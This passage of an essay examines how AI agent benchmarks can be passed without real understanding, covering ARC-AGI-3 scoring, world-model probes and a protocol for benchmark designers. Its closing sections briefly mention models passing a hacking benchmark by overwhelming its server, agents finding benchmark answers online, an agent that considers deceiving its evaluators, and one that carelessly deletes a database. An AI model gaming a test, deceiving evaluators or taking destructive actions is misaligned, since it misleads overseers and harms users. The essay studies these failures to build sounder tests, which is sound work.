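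The records of the exploration phase may be more informative than the scores. Resets made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, and waiting without acting made up another eighth. For every model, the two together came to less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as they would in a controlled experiment, where they return to the same starting point, change one thing and see what differs. The models repeated much less. Warrier and colleagues note that this is a correlation and doesn't show that resetting more would have raised the models' scores.

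Models also had trouble giving up a rule. On the masked-frame test, some recognised that the new observations contradicted what they had learned while exploring, but they still answered using the old rule instead of updating their world model.

### Probing what a model has inferred

Researchers can also test what a model has learned from data it already predicts very well. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a study of taxi routes by Keyon Vafa and others, is an early example. The team trained small language models on turn-by-turn directions until the models could produce a valid route nearly every time. They then sometimes replaced the turn a model had chosen with a random legal one, forcing a detour that a driver with a good map of the city could handle by finding another route.

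In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), a model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips when there were no detours. It completed 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a forced detour, and only 8% when that chance was 10%. A model trained on random walks through the same streets completed 97% of its trips even when half of its turns were subject to detours. Without detours, the two models' success rates were indistinguishable.

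*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about concluding from failed trips alone that the first model had no proper map. The researchers forced a detour at 75% of turns, each time choosing the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model reached its destination on 63.6% of rides. Many of the failures happened because the model's internal record of its position had weakened after repeated detours, and when the researchers edited that record, rides recovered. A driver who has lost track of where they are will take wrong turns even with a perfect map, so some failures under detours may occur even when the model's map is fairly good.

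In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Newton's law of gravity explains these orbits, so they tested whether the model had learned anything like that law. They gave the trained model a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and checked its predictions for the remaining forces. A model that had already learned Newton's law in some form should need few examples to get these right.

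The model predicted forces badly. Vafa and colleagues then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one body, not on distance. As a control, they ran the same search on the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and found the correct law every time. The task was therefore possible to learn from the examples.

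A similar test used the board game Othello. When models had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The models had been trained to predict legal moves, and they had kept about as much information about the board as that required. Nothing in the original task could have exposed this unintended rule.

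Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary label, so the model had to learn which bins were near each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained similar models on plain coordinates, adding some noise to make the models more stable. Models given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, while those given only the most recent positions calculated forces, as Newton did.

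Both kinds of model can predict orbits. The curve-fitting model understands something about planets, since an ellipse is a real regularity in their motion. It lacks the concept of force, which it didn't need for prediction. The 2025 result therefore doesn't necessarily show a general failure to form world models. It is still evidence that near-perfect prediction doesn't reveal which world model, if any, a system has learned.

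### Carrying a rule to a new instance

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed the 20 text games in *Learn2Play Bench* to test whether an agent that gets better with practice has learned a rule or just remembered what worked. The rules are hidden and sometimes contrary to common sense. In one game, you get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. An agent plays each game several times and can carry over what it has learned.

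In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change with every attempt while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues also ran these games without the changes, so the agent met the same situation ten times, and compared how quickly scores rose with and without them. The figures below are points gained per attempt, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the game. The models shown all used the same harness, and the Qwen row covers nine games instead of ten.

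| Model | Same situation each time | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Of the seven models, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation stayed the same but second slowest when it changed. Qwen improved slowest in the first condition and fastest in the second. Overall, the ranking in the first condition was almost the reverse of the ranking in the second.

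In one game, the agent picks dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. The logs show that in several attempts of one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had sometimes rejected the dish in that position. It described this as a policy in its notes. Kimi K3 instead compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, ruled out temperature in the next attempt and then tested saltiness.

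These slopes are a rough measure because they come from three trials per game and because an agent that plays well from the start has little room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher across the full set of games in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the shared one, but in the unchanging condition it improved more slowly in Codex, at 2.51 points per attempt.

An agent can also score low in these games even when it knows the rule. Opus 5, playing an innkeeper, correctly stated which guests could not go in which rooms, but it then filled the rooms one by one without looking ahead and left no safe room for the last guest. On the next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests who had the fewest options. It knew the rule both times, so the first attempt failed because of poor planning. Some failures on the Potemkin tests may similarly have come from a lack of skill.

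### World models written as code

In most of these tests, researchers have to infer an agent's world model from its behaviour. It would be easier if the agent wrote the model down in a form that a computer could run. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that does this:

1. The agent writes a Python program that represents the state of the game, what each action does to it and what counts as winning.
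2. A second program replays every action the agent has taken so far and compares each predicted screen with the recorded one.
3. If any cell is different, the agent revises its program. It also gets regular reminders to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
4. The agent looks for a winning sequence of moves inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
5. It carries out the plan in the real game one move at a time, and stops if the screen isn't what the program predicted.

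The reminders to simplify are included because many programs fit a short history. At the extreme, a program could list every screen the agent has seen and the screen that followed. Rather like Block's table of conversations, it would reproduce the past perfectly but couldn't predict anything new.

In July 2026 Rodionov published a comparison of four versions of this agent, to find out which parts mattered. One had to keep only a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain a program, another had to simplify the program as well, and the last had to do all of this and check the program against the record. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* gives these average scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games:

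| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Rodionov had expected larger differences between the designs. The version with checks scored highest every time, but sometimes by less than a point, and it used about two to three times the computing power of the text-only version. Simply having to maintain a program made GPT-5.5 do slightly worse. Switching to a better model or giving it more time to reason usually mattered more than the design. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text-only agent finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

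So an agent doesn't need to maintain a program to play these games well. It may still need a world model, because all four versions had to keep one in some form, and even the text-only agent could write and run short scripts. Each version played each game only once, so small differences in the table may be noise. On one game, the version with checks scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort but between 48 and 100 in the other three settings.

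In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that code helped more. They removed one part at a time from their own harness, which also has the model write and test a program. With Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games, the full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose lowered the score to 58.8%, and dropping the check against past observations lowered it to 62.3%. The score fell most, to 52.4%, without the step that compares each new screen with the prediction and stops at a mismatch. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, because in Rodionov's July study only the version with checks had a tool for this kind of live check in its files, and that version's instructions never mentioned the tool.

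The live check matters because a program can reproduce everything that has happened and still contain the wrong rule. In the game with the coloured doors, a program with the rule "the nearest door opens" would match all 20 recorded levels. Zeng and colleagues describe a real case from the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, where the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. An agent without the live check assumed it could reuse them. As long as a player has visited each station only once, both rules fit the record. The agent carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that its predictions were wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

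An agent's history is also a biased sample, because the agent chose the actions in it. If it believes that a wall is solid, it may never try to walk through the wall, and so never see evidence against the belief. A good score on past observations is therefore most convincing when the agent has looked for observations that could prove it wrong.

### Slips and missing concepts

An agent that passes one version of a task and fails another may lack the concept, or it may just have made an occasional mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good data for telling these apart. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Each model answered every question six times, and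 the paper uses these answers to estimate how often the model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%. That looks like a sign that the models' grasp of these tasks is shakier than their scores suggest, but the arithmetic is less alarming. Suppose a model understands everything and makes a random slip on 3% of its answers. Its chance of getting five answers in a row right is

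0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

A fall from 97% to 86% therefore doesn't require any missing concept at all. Independent slips are enough, and it takes only five answers.

Independent errors would lower the chance of getting all 16 answers right even further, to about 61% (0.97^16). The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be clustered, and the pattern of those clusters can help show whether a model understands the concept. A model that lacks a concept should tend to fail all four questions in the group that depends on it, whereas one that has the concept but has trouble reading one picture should repeatedly fail that question and get the other three right.

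If a model always fails 16 of the 544 questions, about 3%, and each is in a different group, it passes 120 of the 136 groups, or 88%. If the same 16 questions make up four whole groups, it passes 132 groups, or 97%. The second model is missing concepts, yet it has the higher consistency score. A low consistency score alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model fails to understand.

Kelly and colleagues checked how errors were distributed across groups of four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures within a group were unrelated, it should have passed all four questions in about 77.4% of the groups, but it did so in 80.5%. For the 12 best models, the observed rate was between 2 and 8 points higher than unrelated failures would give. Failures therefore clustered by group, but only slightly. In most of the groups where one of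 these models failed at all, it failed only one question.

Errors did cluster in a broader category, vision, with misread pictures accounting for 73% of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and following procedures, but 69.9% of those on vision. Extra reasoning helped it enormously on mathematics and procedures but hardly at all on vision. A model that miscounts overlapping keys on a ring probably understands counting but can't make out the keys.

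A smaller set of errors looks more like a real failure of understanding. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle even though a crucial detail was different.

### When the variant is hard for other reasons

Changing a task can make it harder in ways unrelated to the concept. In one group of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failures in total on the other three questions. Reviewers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic. It seems unlikely that 15 models understood the concept in the other three questions but not in this one, so something else about the variant was probably difficult.

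Researchers usually answer this objection by testing people on the variant. If people do as well on it as on the original, it isn't harder in general, and a model's drop needs another explanation. This comparison makes the Atari results persuasive for most of the 15 games. The Ms. Pac-Man result can be set aside because people also did worse on the new maze. Kelly and colleagues can't answer the objection this way for their spatial variant, because they tested people only on the original question in each group. On the 136 original questions they kept, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, and nobody had to answer the same question repeatedly.

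Comparing agents with people only helps if the right people take part. In *Learn2Play Bench*, 21 to 30 people played each game, and the best player on each game scored 84.3 on average, just ahead of the best agent at 81.8. The average over all players was 43.6, lower than every agent setup except one. Depending on which human score is used, the study could support the claim that people learn hidden rules better than agents or much worse.

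They also can't rule out a difficulty that only models have. Across the question types that Kelly and colleagues started with, the easier a type was for people, the harder it tended to be for models (correlation −0.64). A variant can therefore be trivial for people but hard for a model because of how the model takes in the picture. AutumnBench has the same weakness as the ConceptARC comparison, because people watched coloured grids move in real time while the models read long lists of colour names.

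## Designing benchmarks in which success is better evidence

Researchers usually alter a task because they doubt a benchmark that someone else has released. Designers can do some of this work earlier by considering, as they build the test, how an agent could pass without understanding the intended concept. ARC Prize did a lot of this for ARC-AGI-3, so it is a good example of which design choices help and what they miss.

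### Games that stored answers don't fit

The program that replays human moves scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Tycho, an agent by Jens Lehmann and others that uses a model to work out how to play the games, also scores 100% on them, according to ARC Prize's community leaderboard. Readers therefore can't tell from a public score alone which kind of agent earned it.

ARC Prize therefore bases its official scores on private games. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and half are for ARC Prize's contest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games' mechanics overlap little with the public games', so studying the public games should help only a little. This fits the experience of Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who took third place in an early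 round of the contest and told ARC Prize that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results.

The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each game takes 200 lines of code to solve on its own, the test rejects the pair only if one program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both. Two games that share half their rules might need a 300-line program and would count as distinct, so the test mostly catches near copies.

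Private games can leak because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies whose models it tests, though its testing policy requires these companies not to keep the data. ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak. This check works only if the public games are easier. If they are harder, private scores start out higher, and a leak would widen the gap. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, but the testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones with the official harness, which supports the paper's description, but that is only one model.

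Other design choices make it harder to win with a partial understanding of the game. Every game has several mechanics, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. ARC Prize considers it a design mistake to just scale up one mechanic. In ka59, Opus 4.7's false belief that clicking teleports its character held up in the first level but not the second, which is the kind of result the designers want. The designers have longer names for the games, but ARC Prize publishes only four-character codes because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

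### Testing the games on people first

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and required that at least two of them finish each game. This requirement guards against mistaking a model's score of zero on an impossible game for evidence about the model.

The players also had to be new to the game. During the 2025 preview, ARC Prize collected data online and counted only each person's first run, but it couldn't rule out that people had practised before logging in. For the full benchmark, it brought people to a testing centre and gave them one attempt at each game.

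ARC Prize describes the result as "100% solvable by humans", which is easy to misread as meaning that people usually finish the games. In the human data that ARC Prize released for the public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35, while all 10 finished r11l. A LessWrong user, momom2, calls the contrast between the 100% figure and the early AI scores of under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would give the result they wanted. That seems too strong, because ARC Prize openly states the rule behind the figure, and the rule does show that the games are possible.

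A model may fail a game that people can solve because of the game's format rather than the concept it is meant to test. To find out how much of the difficulty was visual, *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official leaderboard, cleared every level of all five. People need fewer steps than models in the original games, but they did not in the text versions. The comparison is rough, because some of the games' spatial logic could not be put into text and the official score comes from different games. The result is still a reason to include a version in another format when a benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can work out rules, not whether it can read grids.

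### How the score works

An agent that tries everything will eventually win many levels. ARC-AGI-3 makes this a poor strategy by scoring the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

ARC Prize scores an agent on each level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the agent took and squaring the result. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without squaring, they would score 50% and 10%, which is high for an agent that is mostly guessing.

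The 1% score can't occur on the official leaderboard, though, because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. The agent that needs 100 actions would be stopped after 50 and score zero, and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. This limit affects search agents most. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, so an agent is allowed 250. The winner of the 2025 preview contest used about 14,000 actions per level it completed.

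The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that clears only the first level at human pace earns 1/15 of the full score. The public games have between six and ten levels, so the first level counts for even less.

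| Levels in the game | Score for clearing only the first | Score for clearing all but the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 81.8% |

These figures assume that the agent matches the human baseline on each level it clears. The weighting gives little credit for a lucky win on a tutorial level and most of the credit for levels where an agent with a wrong theory is more likely to do badly.

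The formulas in *ARC-AGI-3* don't quite match its text. The text limits a level score to 115%, but the equation applies that limit before squaring, which allows 132%. The formulas also use five levels, although the paper's description of the games requires at least six. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limit the level score itself to 115% and use five levels only in an example.

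The difference can be large. Suppose an agent gets the maximum score on the first five levels of a six-level game, then takes twice as many actions as people do on the last level. It would score 89% under the current rules but 100% under the paper's equation.

According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize raised the limit from 1.0 in April 2026 and changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median. It had found a level where one unlucky early choice made the best possible result unreachable. It had also found that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not get 100%. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

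As a side effect, a perfect score no longer means that the agent matched people on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. An agent that gets the maximum score on each of the first five levels of a six-level game can use about 26% more actions than people on the last level and still get 100%.

momom2 also objects that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI matches the best human, and that it hides superhuman play. The second point is right. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the median person, and its score would have been nearly the same if it had only just matched that person. The first point is an exaggeration. The baseline is a median, and an agent that needs 20% more actions than people still gets 69% for the level, while one that needs 50% more gets 44%.

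### What efficiency leaves open

Efficiency measures how quickly an agent learned to win, but not which rule it learned. On an easy level, an agent can win as quickly with a wrong rule as with the right one.

The scoring even penalizes an agent for checking its rule. If people need 20 actions for a level, an agent that guesses the rule and wins in 20 gets 100%. Another agent that spends 10 extra actions checking that no other rule fits wins in 30 and gets 44%, although it may understand the game better. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes that restarting a level also counts as an action. This discourages experiments like the ones people seemed to run in AutumnBench, where restarts carried no penalty.

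A designer could address this by adding a test after the agent wins. The agent might have to predict what a few new actions would do, or play one more level in which a single rule has changed. Any actions it had used to check its understanding would then help its score.

High efficiency also doesn't show whether an agent learns fast or needs less exploration because it has practised on lookalike games. *ARC-AGI-3* identifies this risk but does not measure how much such practice would help. One could measure it by giving two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on lookalike games and the other on unrelated tasks, and comparing them on the private games.

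ARC Prize tries to reduce the risk by limiting which models it tests. To have a model tested, a company that offers it commercially must earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that such companies are under pressure to make models that work well in general. This requirement probably keeps out models built only for the benchmark, but a large company can afford to train a generally useful model and also give it plenty of practice on puzzle games.

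### The agent that did nothing

ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually simple grader because the game itself registers a win. Benchmarks for office work or programming need graders that people write, and these are easier to get wrong.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such faults. Two parts cover task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. An outcome is valid if the grader accepts the work when the agent has done the task and rejects it otherwise. A third part covers what designers should report, including known faults.

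Their best-known example comes from the airline tasks in τ-Bench. In some of these, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, so the booking database should stay the same. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves it the same. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

The do-nothing agent's 38% score means it passed about 19 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. A pass on those 19 doesn't distinguish an agent that knows the policy from one that does nothing, but a pass on one of the others could still be good evidence. Designers should therefore look at which tasks a do-nothing agent passes and not just at its average score.

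Benchmark designers could repair the 19 tasks by pairing each one with a nearly identical request that the policy allows. An agent would pass the pair only if it refused the original request and granted the new one, so an agent that refuses everything would fail.

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark in which some models passed by overwhelming the server, and reported that this reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. A checklist can only catch faults that someone has thought of. But running an agent that does nothing is an easy check to think of, and it revealed a serious problem in a widely used benchmark.

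### What 445 benchmarks had in common

In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. To assess construct validity, they had 29 experts examine how each paper defined the quality its benchmark was meant to measure, chose tasks and interpreted scores. Many papers used terms with disputed meanings, such as "reasoning". Only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

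The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure and keep other skills from affecting the result. They should choose tasks that represent the whole concept, disclose the limits of any dataset they reuse, and prepare for the tasks to appear in training data. After testing, they should compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and explain why the score supports their claim.

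The second recommendation is hard to follow. ConceptARC was meant to test abstract concepts, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12 percentage points on it for formatting its answers differently. Designers also need more than error analysis, because a shortcut that works produces no errors. The review can't show how much its recommendations help, because it examined papers and did not compare results from benchmarks that do and don't follow the recommendations.

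### Running the same task again

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They report that an agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% all ten times. The agent passed the other 42% in some runs and failed them in others, so the result of a single run on those tasks depended partly on chance.

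A failure on a second run doesn't necessarily mean that the first pass was luck. Some of the instructions were ambiguous, so an agent could do something reasonable that the grader marked as wrong. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the grader's criteria, all three models they tested succeeded in three runs out of three more often.

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions |
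|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

They used the grading code to help write the new instructions, and tried to leave out details that would make the tasks trivial. The new instructions may still have made some tasks a little easier. But some of the agents' apparent unreliability seems to have come from unclear tasks.

They also made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment between runs. The share of tasks completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, although only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Kimi's share hardly changed. Repeating a task with small surface changes therefore gives somewhat more information than repeating it exactly.

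Repeated runs can't expose a shortcut that works every time, such as running to the right in CoinRun, so designers need variants as well.

### A protocol for designers

These methods have a natural order, and the game with the coloured keys and doors illustrates each step. An agent won 20 levels of that game, and three different rules could explain its wins.

1. **State the concept and the claim.** The concept might be that a key opens only the door of its own colour. The claim might be that an agent that passes can apply this rule wherever the doors are.
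2. **List the other ways to pass.** Here they include going to the nearest door, going left with a red key, guessing, replaying stored moves and exploiting a bug. People who did not design the game should add to the list.
3. **Run agents that lack the concept.** One acts at random, one does nothing, and one plays back recorded wins. The designers should repair any task that one of them passes, or leave it out of claims about understanding. They should also submit a correct solution, to make sure that the grader accepts it.
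4. **Fix the variants in advance.** Some should change only the surface, such as the colour of the walls. Others should change the right answer, for instance by moving the red door to the other side. The designers should write down what each rule on their list predicts.
5. **Test agents and people, more than once.** Both should get the original levels and the variants.
6. **Inspect a random sample of wins.** Readers need a written rubric that allows "cannot tell", and they should read some failures too.
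7. **Publish the logs and the harness settings.** Other people can then check the readers' judgements, and find out what the agent was able to see and remember.
8. **Report the raw score beside the share of wins judged sound.** The report should include the uncertainty in both figures and the scores of the agents from step 3.

A designer can do the first four steps before spending much on testing, because they don't require running any of the models the benchmark will compare. Step 3 can also find graders that are too strict. Kirgis and colleagues mention that CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Opus 4.5 by 17%.

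Designers should choose the variants before seeing any results. If they choose variants partly because agents do badly on them, as in the study of simplified Atari games, they can't use the results to estimate how often agents fail.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that careful design doesn't make it unnecessary to read logs, because designers can't foresee every exploit and more capable agents will probably find more creative ones. The list in step 2 will always be incomplete, so step 6 is partly a search for shortcuts missing from it. If someone reading the logs finds a new shortcut, the designers can add it to the list and write a variant for it. They should then try that variant on fresh runs.

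The last step could produce a line such as "passed 80% of tasks; 36 of 50 sampled wins were sound; the do-nothing agent passed 2%". This keeps the reproducible raw score separate from the judgement of which wins were sound, which other people may dispute. Multiplying the two into one "true" score would hide that disagreement and count as failures any wins that the readers could not classify.

### Cost and leaks

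Repeated testing can be expensive. ARC Prize published 12 results for GPT-6 Astra, covering six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. The runs cost about $358,000 in total, and each cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Under that policy, ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average of several, which is understandable at these prices. A designer with less money could repeat a random subset of the tasks to estimate how much the score depends on chance.

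Testing people can be cheaper than testing a leading model. The 486 people who tried the candidate games received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each person came once, the session fees totalled about $56,000 to $68,000, excluding the cost of staff and the testing centre.

Reading logs takes skilled people's time, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that it provides information at far lower cost than running more evaluations. This seems right for agents that are expensive to run, since the runs already exist. But if a benchmark costs only a few dollars to run, running an extra variant could be cheaper than paying someone to read logs for an hour.

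Publishing logs can also ruin a benchmark. A full replay of a private game shows the game and how to win it, so anyone who has the replay can build a playback agent or train a model on it. This risk is real, since agents taking AssistantBench came across its answers online. But if designers publish nothing, outsiders can't check how the agents won.

One compromise is to publish full logs for public tasks and let a few independent reviewers read the logs for private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers could publish their rubric and the number of wins they judged sound. The examples ARC Prize quotes from Astra's notes come from public games, so they don't leak private ones. But an agent may win public and private games in different ways, especially if its developers have studied the public ones, so public logs can't fully replace a review of the private logs.

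Designers can also publish private logs after they retire the tasks. ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, and Faisal reports that it aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The logs would come too late to correct the first headlines, but they would still help researchers find out what the old scores meant.

### If only results matter

Some people would say that most of this is unnecessary, because a company that wants its bugs fixed may not care whether the agent understands them. If the test tasks are a fair sample of the company's work, and the grader checks everything the company cares about, the company can use the pass rate to predict how often the agent will succeed, without needing a theory of understanding.

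Kirgis and colleagues reply that some important facts never show up in the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators but decides to answer honestly could give the same answer as one that never considered deception. This is a good argument when judging whether an agent is safe, but it is less convincing to a buyer who only needs a correct answer.

Test tasks are rarely a fair sample of future work, which is a harder problem for the outcomes-only view. When software changes or customers ask for things that weren't in the test, what the agent does depends on the rule it follows.

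Outcomes may be all a buyer needs when the work stays much the same and someone checks each result. They are a worse guide when failures are rare and serious. An agent that deletes a customer's database once in every 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-job test without doing so. Its score would then look the same as a safe agent's, but someone reading the logs might notice that it runs delete commands without checking which database it is connected to.
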